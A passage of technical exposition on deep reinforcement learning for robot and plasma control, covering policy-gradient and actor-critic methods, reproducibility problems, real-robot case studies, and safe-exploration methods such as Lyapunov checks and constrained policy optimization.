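DQN needs one output for every action, which suits a joystick but not the seven-joint arm, whose 2,187 combined actions would become 19 million with eleven settings per joint instead of three. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by having a network produce the action itself. For each motor, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the actual force at random from that curve. Seven motors then need only seven outputs. The weights change in the direction given by

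$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right]$$

where J is the expected return. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The other factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more probable. Suppose the curve for one motor has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the program draws a force of 0.5 that turns out to have an advantage of 2. The push on the centre is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the centre moves to 0.01. With an advantage of −2 it would move to −0.01.

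Actor-critic methods get more information from each run than classical policy search, which used a single number per run. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate values, so that every action receives its own score. They then use these scores to adjust the policy, called the actor.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced, combines this with the devices from DQN. Its actor μ(s) outputs one definite action, and its critic estimates Q(s,a). The update is

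$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as each motor force changes. The second is how each force changes with the actor's weights. Together they give the change in weights that would raise the critic's estimate. The program does not have to search all possible actions for the best one, but the actor can only be as good as the critic's slopes. DDPG adds random noise to the actions for exploration, learns from a replay memory, and uses target copies of both networks that slowly follow the originals.

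Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It scored competitively with a planning program that had full access to the simulator's equations, and in some tasks it did better, even when learning from images. Without target networks, it learned very poorly in many tasks. In a car-racing game, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others failed to produce a sensible one.

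Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, also learns from a replay memory. SAC uses a stochastic policy and adds a reward bonus for varying its actions, which encourages exploration.

A different line of work limits how far each update can change the policy. The advantages come from data that the old policy collected, so they are a poor guide to a very different policy. If an update goes badly wrong, the new policy also collects worse data for the next one. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) improves the policy subject to a ceiling on the average difference between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a simpler substitute. It maximises

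$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

With ε at 0.2, if an action with a positive advantage starts with a probability of 10%, the objective rises until that probability reaches 12% and then stays flat. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where random actions score 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. The version with no limit on the change in probability scored −0.39, mainly because it did far worse than random actions on one task.

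PPO's clipping discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to TRPO's constraint. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that the clipping can fail badly when someone changes the network without adjusting other settings. With a larger policy network, PPO's score on a hopping task fell from 2,790 to 61, and its updates changed the policy 33 times as much on average. Even a strict limit would restrict only how much the policy changes, and a small change in the arm's policy can be enough to bring the gripper into contact with a person's hand.

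### What engineers gave up

The first thing engineers lose is features with known meaning. They can still observe the network's outputs. Mnih and colleagues showed that, over 30 frames of Seaquest, DQN's value estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as a torpedo was about to hit the enemy, and fell back once the enemy was gone. This is reassuring for those frames, but the network has no weight labelled "distance to enemy" that someone could inspect to predict what happens in other frames.

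Using deep networks also meant losing the general guarantee of convergence. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their seven games, but this is evidence only about those games. The usual signs of progress are also hard to interpret. DQN's predicted values rose smoothly during training while its actual scores jumped up and down, because a small change in the weights can send the agent to quite different states.

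The third loss is repeatability. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and so determines the network's initial weights and exploratory actions. Irpan trained a policy ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the seed. Three of the runs failed, a rate that Irpan says counts as working in this field.

The pendulum has only three input values and one motor, so high dimension can't be the direct cause of these failures. They came with the learning method, which people adopted because they needed it for high-dimensional tasks. A table of 30,000 entries can handle a version of the pendulum, with a proof that learning converges. An engineer with a low-dimensional problem can therefore avoid this kind of unreliability by keeping the table, but an engineer who needs a camera can't.

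Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on a simulated running task with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.0016. Irpan points out that careful selection of the runs can produce gaps like this, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. The spread between runs is real, though, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Scores also varied with the software, as three implementations of TRPO with the same network size scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task.

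A fixed seed makes a single run repeatable if the simulator is deterministic, which helps an engineer reproduce a fault. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies with PPO on a simulated hovering task and found that the learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds varied widely. This variation matters for safety even if a manufacturer trains ten policies and tests only the best, because the tests apply only to that network. If the manufacturer retrains it to fix a fault, the new network may behave differently in situations unrelated to the fault, so much of the testing has to be repeated.

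Larger networks have made many other kinds of machine learning more reliable, but in reinforcement learning they often perform worse. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DQN, Rainbow, PPO and a newer Q-learning method consistently performed worse as their networks grew. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes this as an unsolved problem, but lists several remedies that help, including layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) and removing unneeded weights during training.

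Some recent designs do benefit from size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) builds on BRO and SimbaV2, two algorithms based on SAC whose critics improve as they become wider. *TQL* (2026) reports that larger value networks still often perform worse, and proposes a change that lets transformers, the type of network behind language models, improve with size when used as value networks. These designs have made large networks more usable, mostly as measured by average scores. An average can rise while one training run in ten still fails, so a manufacturer would have to check each run separately.

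## Learned control of real robots and vehicles

Engineers applied deep reinforcement learning to real machines despite its unreliable training, partly because they found ways to limit what it had to learn. In an early example, Levine and colleagues trained a network with 92,000 parameters to control one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Twenty times a second, the network received a colour camera image and the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and gripper, about 200,000 values in all. It output a torque (turning force) for each of the arm's seven joints. The state underlying the inputs had only 14 to 32 dimensions, depending on the task.

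### Guided policy search

Letting the network learn by its own trial and error would have taken far too many trials, and an untrained network would have sent nearly random torques to a real arm. Levine and colleagues therefore split the problem. Simple controllers work out how to do the task, and the network learns to reproduce their actions from camera images. The method, guided policy search, works like this:

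1. The target object, for example a bottle that needs its cap, goes into one of several known positions. Each position gets its own controller, which computes the torques $u_t$ from the full state $x_t$ with a separate set of weights for every time step: $u_t = K_t x_t + k_t + \text{noise}$.
2. The robot runs these controllers and records states, torques and camera images.
3. The algorithm fits a simple model of the arm's movements to the recordings and uses it to improve the controllers. As in TRPO, it limits how far each update can go, because the model is only accurate near the recorded movements.
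4. The network trains on the recordings. Its input is the camera image, and the correct answer is the torque that the controller computed from the full state.
5. The algorithm shifts the controllers towards the network's behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the two agree.

Step 5 addresses a weakness of plain imitation, which provides no examples for the unfamiliar states the network's own errors lead to. Shifting the controllers provides examples from the states the network is likely to reach.

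Only the controllers need the full state, and they are used only during training. To supply it, the robot held the bottle in its left gripper, so that its joint angles gave the bottle's position. The network never received that position as an input and had to find the bottle in the image, so nobody had to measure the position after training. Levine and colleagues covered the left arm with cloth to keep the network from using the arm as a clue.

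The partly trained network never had to run on the robot, which is a safety advantage. It also means reinforcement learning trained only the simple controllers, while the network learned from correct answers through supervised learning. Each task took between 156 and 288 five-second trials, plus about 1,000 images to pretrain the vision layers.

Levine and colleagues compared this end-to-end training with training the vision layers separately to locate the object and then keeping them fixed. The changed scenes included clutter, clothes on the coat rack, and the shape-sorting cube on a table instead of in the robot's gripper.

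| Task | Vision layers | Training positions | New positions | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | End-to-end | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Separate | 88.9% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Shape-sorting cube | End-to-end | 96.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| | Separate | 70.4% | 83.3% | 40% |
| Toy hammer | End-to-end | 91.1% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| | Separate | 62.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Bottle cap | End-to-end | 88.9% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
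| | Separate | 55.6% | 58.3% | 27.5% |

End-to-end training performed best in every comparison, but some of the tests were small. The 83.3% success rate for the bottle cap in new positions comes from 10 successes in 12 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The drop to 62.5% in changed scenes is based on 40 trials and is unlikely to be due to chance. Levine and colleagues also report that the policies tended to do poorly when the background changed drastically or when other objects touched or hid the target.

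Levine and colleagues also tried a third version, closer to conventional engineering, in which the vision network estimated the object's position and the control layers worked from that estimate. It never got the block into the cube and succeeded at the hammer task in fewer than one trial in five. Its position estimates were about a centimetre off, while many of the tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error. This version was the easiest to check in parts, because an engineer can compare an estimated position with a measured one. The end-to-end network reduces the image to 32 points learned during training. The researchers could plot these points and see that many lay on the bottle or the gripper, but there is no correct location to compare them with.

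### Half a million grasps

Each of those policies handled one task with one kind of object. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to pick up objects that it had never encountered. They used a form of Q-learning in which a network with 1.2 million parameters processed a camera image of 668,352 values. Each action specified how to move and rotate the gripper, and whether to open it, close it or stop. To choose an action, the program scored 64 random candidates with the Q-network, drew 64 more that resembled the best six, and picked from those. It therefore did not need a separate output for every action, as DQN does, or an actor network, as DDPG does.

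Seven robot arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, about 800 robot hours. The arms first collected data using a simple scripted policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, then switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time. Staff replaced the objects every four hours during the working day, and the robots ran unattended at night and at weekends.

A policy that learned only from these recordings grasped unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. After another 28,000 attempts that included its own latest behaviour, it reached 96%, compared with 78% for an earlier method that did not plan beyond the next grasp. Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* reports 700 test grasps, so the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. But success fell to 76% when one robot had to empty a bin in 30 attempts, because the last few objects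 were small and often stuck in corners.

In a smaller experiment, an early version of the policy succeeded in 53% of grasps when the image was its only input. Adding whether the gripper was open raised this to 58%, and adding the gripper's height as well raised it to 70%. Both facts are in principle visible in the image, so the improvement suggests that replacing known state variables with pixels reduces performance even when the pixels contain the same information.

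### Practice in simulation

Eight hundred hours of use causes a lot of wear on a robot, yet provides very little experience for learning a difficult task. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, about 140,000 times as much. The policy controls 20 of the hand's joints, with 11 settings each, which makes about 7 × 10²⁰ combined actions. The network chooses a setting for each joint separately, so it needs only 220 outputs.

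A policy that has adapted to one simulator may fail on the real machine, so the researchers used domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training in the hope that the policy will handle reality as another variation. In earlier work, the same laboratory had set the ranges by hand. The 2019 version, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulated world that matches measurements of the real hand. It repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range grows if the policy does well and shrinks if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the heaviest cubes weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

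The clearest evidence for randomization comes from the vision network, which estimated the cube's orientation. Without randomization, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. The average angle between two random orientations is about 126 degrees, so the network did no better than guessing on real images. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

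Reinforcement learning trained only the finger movements. The vision network learned from labelled simulated images, and an ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn. A motion-capture system measured the fingertips, and in most experiments sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The policy received a few dozen numbers and no pixels. During training, the critic also had access to the simulator's exact positions and velocities, but as with the PR2, the system didn't need full information after training.

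The best policy completed a full scramble, which takes 43 successful moves, in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. When cameras replaced the sensors inside the cube, the policy completed no full scrambles and got halfway in 2 trials. Even after 13,000 simulated years of training, it performed much worse when it had to estimate the cube's state from images.

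### Walking and flying

Most walking robots that used reinforcement learning before 2022 had no vision. They sensed their own joints and found obstacles by stepping on them, because depth sensors are error-prone and can register a shiny floor as a trench or an overhanging branch as a wall. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added vision to ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without making it depend on vision.

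The method resembles guided policy search. In simulation, reinforcement learning trained a teacher policy that was given the exact shape of the ground. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from joint measurements and a height map with deliberately added noise, errors and gaps. The student had a recurrent network, so it could compare the map with what the legs had recently touched and walk without the map if it was wrong. Only the student ran on the robot, where separate software built the map from depth sensor data.

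ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre hike on a Swiss mountain without falling, stopping only for new batteries and a detached shoe. It took 78 minutes, close to the 76 that a hiking planner suggests for people. Miki and colleagues also report no falls in their other outings, which included snow, forests and caves. This is impressive, but the hike alone is too short to statistically rule out a true rate of more than two falls an hour. The other outings lower the highest plausible rate by an amount that depends on how long they lasted.

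Their controlled comparison with an earlier blind policy is stronger evidence that vision helped. The blind robot often got stuck on 20-centimetre steps, while the robot with vision reliably climbed 30.5-centimetre ones. On an obstacle course, people had to lift and push the blind robot to get it through. The robot with vision also walked twice as fast on flat ground. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion*, a 2022 review, attributes this to the robot's ability to confirm that the ground is flat.

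*ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) later added more athletic movement. It trained separate skills for walking, jumping, climbing and crouching, and a higher-level policy that chooses between them.

Drone racing leaves less time to correct mistakes. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built Swift, which raced against three human champions on a course of seven gates. It won 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. It also flew the fastest race.

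Swift carries a camera, but its reinforcement learning policy receives 31 numbers rather than images. These describe the drone's state, the next gate and the previous action. A separately trained neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, and conventional software combines them with motion-sensor readings and a map of the course to estimate where the drone is. The policy outputs four numbers, the total thrust and the rates of turn about three axes, which a standard flight controller converts into motor commands. The policy network has about 21,000 parameters, less than a quarter as many as the PR2's, and training it took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

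The policy still had to allow for errors in the drone's estimated position. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the estimates and the drone's movements differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation, and trained the policy further. They also rewarded it for keeping the next gate in view, which makes the position estimates more accurate. But the vision system depends on the course looking as it did in training, and they acknowledge that a change in lighting can make the whole system fail.

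### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma too hot for any solid container. Controllers usually work in stages, first reconstructing the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correcting it. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced much of this process with a single policy that commands all the coils. They trained it in a simulator. According to the review *Plasma Control*, the policy then produced several plasma shapes on the real machine and held two separate plasmas at once.

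Policies that control fusion plasma must handle many inputs and outputs quickly, because instabilities can grow within milliseconds. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes one such policy for DIII-D, an American tokamak. The policy takes raw magnetic signals as input, learns in a simulator and runs inside the machine's existing control system. The journal *Nuclear Fusion* published a demonstration in 2026. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the approach to one kind of plasma instability.

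The idea has spread to several tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites studies for EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, some of them still in simulation. Neural networks can also be used less radically, without reinforcement learning. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade in which networks quickly calculate which combinations of coils to adjust.

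### How much of the system learns by reinforcement

It would be easy to see these machines as single networks that turn pixels into movement. Most of them are not.

| System | Part that learned by reinforcement | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 arm | Simple controllers, in training only | Camera network, which imitates them |
| QT-Opt arms | Network from image to gripper movement | Control of the individual joints |
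| Robot hand | Finger movements | Vision, fingertip tracking, choice of moves |
| ANYmal (2022) | Teacher policy, in training only | Student policy, height map |
| Swift | Policy with 31 inputs and 4 outputs | Gate detection, position estimate, motor control |
| DIII-D | Policy from magnetic signals to coil commands | The rest of the plasma control system |

Of these systems, only QT-Opt applied reinforcement learning directly to camera images. The networks that finally controlled the PR2 and ANYmal had learned by imitation. The policies for the hand and Swift receive a small set of named quantities instead of camera images, which preserves some of the advantages of low-dimensional controllers. For example, an engineer can state a permitted range for each of Swift's 31 inputs and test the policy throughout those ranges. But this moves part of the problem to the vision system, because someone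 still has to show that it supplies accurate numbers.

### Use in 2026

In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues could list only modest practical uses of deep reinforcement learning: choosing Facebook notifications, cooling Google's data centres, some electronic trading at J.P. Morgan, and robotics and manufacturing. Soon afterwards, the robot ANYmal coped with snow and tree roots using a network that did not change after training, because the training had been so varied. Whittlestone and colleagues had been too pessimistic in expecting that a policy which stopped learning before deployment would suit only strictly regulated, static environments.

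Humanoid robots now learn to walk in much the same way. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 with PPO in randomized simulations. During training, a hand-written safety rule corrected dangerous actions, and the policy lost reward for proposing them. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the rule, including under commands that made ordinarily trained policies fail. Unfamiliar surroundings remain a research problem for walking robots. *PROOF* (2026) proposes a fallback for when what a robot perceives differs from its training.

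Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, generally learn first by imitating recorded demonstrations. Some developers then improve them with reinforcement learning. Driving software also learns largely from recordings of human drivers, and reinforcement learning may follow as a later stage. A robot or car controlled by a neural network is therefore not necessarily an example of deep reinforcement learning, although it shares the problems that come from camera input and opaque networks.

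Learned policies have controlled real hardware in the walking robots, the racing drone and the tokamak. But most of the published results come from experiments that researchers planned and supervised, so they provide much less evidence about how such systems would perform over years of routine work among people unfamiliar with them.

### When greater capability makes a machine safer

There is a good argument that the move to high-dimensional control has made some machines safer. A robot that can see a step is less likely to trip over it. A closed-loop policy can also recover from mistakes and disturbances. When Kalashnikov and colleagues pushed an object out of the gripper, the robot reached for it again or picked up another. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their robot hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand kept turning the cube, although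 training had included none of this. They didn't measure how much these disturbances hurt its performance. When they disabled a joint in simulation, failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adapted, but remained above normal.

The alternative to a learned controller is often a conventional one, which has its own weaknesses. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated a conventional racing controller that follows a path computed in advance. With perfect information, it was the fastest of the methods they compared. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate, it could not finish a lap, while Swift finished in every condition. Swift had an advantage because it had trained on data about those errors. Even when the other methods received the same data about position errors, though, only Swift reliably completed the course.

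This kind of skill would be valuable for the mug-serving arm, because detecting a slipping mug and tightening the grip is safer than continuing with a fixed plan. But none of these experiments tested whether skill at the task also protects people nearby. When ANYmal falls, the danger is mainly to the robot itself. With vision, ANYmal also walks at 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.6, so if it hits someone, it carries four times the kinetic energy.

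A skilled autonomous system is not necessarily cautious either. Human drone-racing pilots can slow down when they are well ahead to reduce the risk of a crash. The autonomous drone Swift cannot tell where its opponent is, and it aims for the fastest expected time whether it is winning or losing. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision.

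## Trial and error when mistakes cause harm

Swift learned in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Whittlestone and colleagues warned that an agent learning on a real machine has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In Q-learning, for example, the estimated value of an action that injures someone stays at its initial value until the agent tries that action, or tries a similar one and function approximation generalizes from the bad result.

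A designer can sometimes let the mug-serving arm learn from a less harmful mistake, for example by penalising it whenever it comes within ten centimetres of a hand. But the designer then has to know in advance what is dangerous, and the arm has to measure the distance.

Safe exploration, one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues set out, means learning without serious accidents. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. Ordinary learning from images falls far short of this. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trained DrQ-v2, a strong image-based method, on a simulated task in which grass counted as unsafe ground. The agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance,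 which would be more than 40 minutes of unsafe behaviour at the arm's 20 decisions a second.

### Safe learning before deep networks

The problem is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divide the earlier work into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores.

An example of the first is to judge a policy by its worst outcome. García and Fernández repeat a small problem by Heger from 1994, in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, apart from a small term that both share. The worst outcome of the first is 44, while the second always gets 310. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first policy, and the worst-case criterion prefers the second. Heger's version of Q-learning keeps the lowest target it has ever computed:

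$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_b \hat Q(s',b)\right)$$

This makes the final policy cautious but doesn't make the learning safe, because the estimate falls only after a bad outcome. A single unlucky result also counts against an action forever. When Gaskett tested the method in 2003 on a simulated walk near a cliff, it was extremely pessimistic.

The second group uses outside knowledge so that the agent doesn't have to start with random actions. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition began with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. Abbeel and Ng derived a helicopter controller from a teacher's demonstrations. In other methods, the agent asks a teacher for advice when it reaches an unfamiliar situation. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández gradually improved a robust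 but mediocre controller on tasks that included parking a car, balancing a pole and hovering a helicopter.

These methods reduced the number of accidents. To guarantee there would be none, researchers needed a way to predict which untried actions were safe.

### A pendulum that never falls

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for an agent to learn to balance a simulated pendulum without letting it fall. The motor is too weak to stop the fall once the pendulum tilts past a certain angle. The safe states are those from which the current policy brings the pendulum back to upright, a set that control engineers call the region of attraction. The agent must stay within this region while it learns.

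The tool for finding this region is a Lyapunov function, v, which assigns each state a number that is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, and positive everywhere else. For many mechanical systems, energy works well as v. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the pendulum can never leave that set of states, much as a marble losing energy in a bowl can't climb out.

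The agent doesn't know the exact dynamics, so it can't calculate the next value of v directly. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and attaches an error margin. The margin is small near past measurements and grows further away. A state x passes the safety check if

$$v(\mu(x)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x) \;<\; v(x) - L\,\tau$$

Here μ(x) is the predicted next state, σ(x) is the model's uncertainty, β sets how cautious the check is, and L_v limits how fast v can change from one state to another. The left side is therefore the highest plausible value of v after the next step. A computer can check only a grid of states, so the term Lτ allows for the states in between. In this term, τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the result can change over that distance.

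Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is now 4, its predicted value is 3.5, the uncertainty adds 0.3 and the grid term is 0.1. The state passes because 3.5 plus 0.3 is 3.8, which is less than 4 minus 0.1, or 3.9. In a less familiar state with an uncertainty of 0.6, the sum is 4.1 and the state fails, even though it may be safe.

Learning then proceeds like this:

1. The agent starts with a controller that works close to upright.
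2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point with v up to c passes the check.
3. Among the actions that would keep the pendulum in this region, it tries the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. The new measurement shrinks the error margins nearby, including those just outside the region. The agent adjusts its policy, and the region can grow.

A system can learn safely by starting in a small region known to be safe and expanding it as it gathers data. Berkenkamp and colleagues began with a pendulum model that had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. The policy was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, so using a neural network does not by itself rule out safe learning.

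The experiment's guarantee is slightly weaker than the theorem's. To learn faster, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives high confidence for each state separately rather than for the whole region at once. The method also depends on realistic error margins. In the experiments of *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which also uses Gaussian processes, most of the remaining violations came from poorly chosen model parameters.

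The larger difficulty is extending the method to the arm. With 100 points per variable, the grid grows as the Q-table did, from 10,000 points for the pendulum to 10²⁸ for the arm's joints. Even that grid would be too coarse, because Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all variables. The gap τ is therefore seven times as large with the arm's 14 variables as with the pendulum's two. Keeping τ the same takes 700 points per variable, or about 7 × 10³⁹ in total. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the curse of dimensionality and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) instead plans whole sequences of safe actions, but tests this on a pendulum and a cart-pole, which are also low-dimensional.

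Other assumptions would fail too. The agent must observe the full state, which a camera doesn't provide. The dynamics must change smoothly, with a known limit on how fast, but an arm's motion changes abruptly when the gripper hits something. A Lyapunov function must also be available. Energy can serve as one for a pendulum, but nobody has an equivalent for a person reaching across a workbench.

### When "nearby" has no clear meaning

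*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) observes that all safe exploration methods restrict the agent to a zone of states and actions. Extending that zone requires judging which untried situations resemble the safe ones. This is easy for the pendulum, which behaves almost identically when its angle differs by half a degree.

Camera images have no such obvious measure. Suppose the light over the workbench dims slightly and each of the image's 921,600 values falls by 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The total difference is 4.6 million. Suppose instead that a hand covering 3,600 pixels moves sideways by its own width and touches the gripper. About 21,600 values change, and if each changes by 100, the total is 2.2 million. By this measure, the harmless change is about twice as large as the dangerous one.

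A neural network can learn a better measure of how similar two images are by comparing its internal numbers for each. But these numbers, like DQN's 256, may leave out the hand if it never affected the return during training. The network needs examples of danger to learn which differences matter for safety, and safe exploration is supposed to avoid collecting those examples.

### Limiting the average cost

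Methods for larger problems mostly settle for a weaker requirement. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function to the five parts of an ordinary one. The cost might be 1 whenever the arm touches the person and 0 otherwise. The agent must then solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is a limit that people choose.

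This separates doing the task from avoiding harm. In the earlier mug example, the penalty for touching someone had to rise from 10 to about 38 before the arm chose the safe detour, and a designer would normally find such a number only by training the arm and looking at the result. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how sensitive training can be to the size of the penalty. Its simulated four-legged robot ran up massive safety costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

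The usual solution lets the penalty adjust itself. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

To see why the two are equivalent, consider a fixed policy and choose λ to make the expression as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger λ lowers the expression without end. If the policy keeps within the limit, the smallest value comes from λ = 0 (or any λ, if the cost is exactly d), and the expression equals J_r. Maximising over policies therefore picks the best one that respects the limit. In practice, a Lagrangian algorithm updates the policy and λ in turn:

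$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

where η is a learning rate. The penalty rises only when the cost is above the limit. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, object that such methods implicitly assume the agent will learn safety by violating it.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to prevent violations by predicting the cost of each new policy before using it. Every update maximises the expected advantage subject to

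$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

Here π_k is the old policy, and A_c is how much more cost an action brings than the old policy's average. The first condition estimates the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. The second is TRPO's limit on how much the policy can change, which keeps this estimate reasonably accurate. If a bad update still exceeds the cost limit, the next update is used only to reduce the cost.

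Achiam and colleagues proved that, if the update is solved exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. This bound can be very loose. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, however, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the theorem rules out nothing.

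In experiments, CPO did much better than this worst case. It kept the cost close to the limit on simulated robots with 9 to 102 state variables, while a Lagrangian method sometimes overshot it during training. These robots had far more variables than the pendulum, but none learned from images.

### What an average allows

An agent can comply perfectly with such a limit and still cause accidents. Suppose the arm may touch the person in at most 1% of attempts. The direct route from the earlier example satisfies this limit and injures someone about ten times in 1,000 attempts. The constraint doesn't identify which attempts will cause injury, and it limits how bad the injuries may be only if the cost function measures severity.

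Discounting makes this worse. With γ at 0.99, a hit at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or 0.0066, so a policy certain to hit the person at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01. Undiscounted costs remove this flaw, but the limit still applies to the average across runs. An agent can meet a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run by having none in 95 runs and 500 in each of the other five.

Setting d to zero would forbid every accident in principle, because costs are never negative. But no finite test can confirm a rate of zero. An arm that touches someone in 1% of attempts, on average, has about a 5% chance of touching nobody in 300 attempts. In a Lagrangian algorithm with a limit of zero, λ could never fall. Achiam and colleagues found that starting λ at 1,000 enforced the limit on their simplest robot but could greatly reduce the return.

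*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) instead limits the probability of reaching any unsafe state within a run, so a late accident counts as much as an early one. The method allows some risk so that it can handle systems for which no policy is completely safe.

### Violations in Safety Gym

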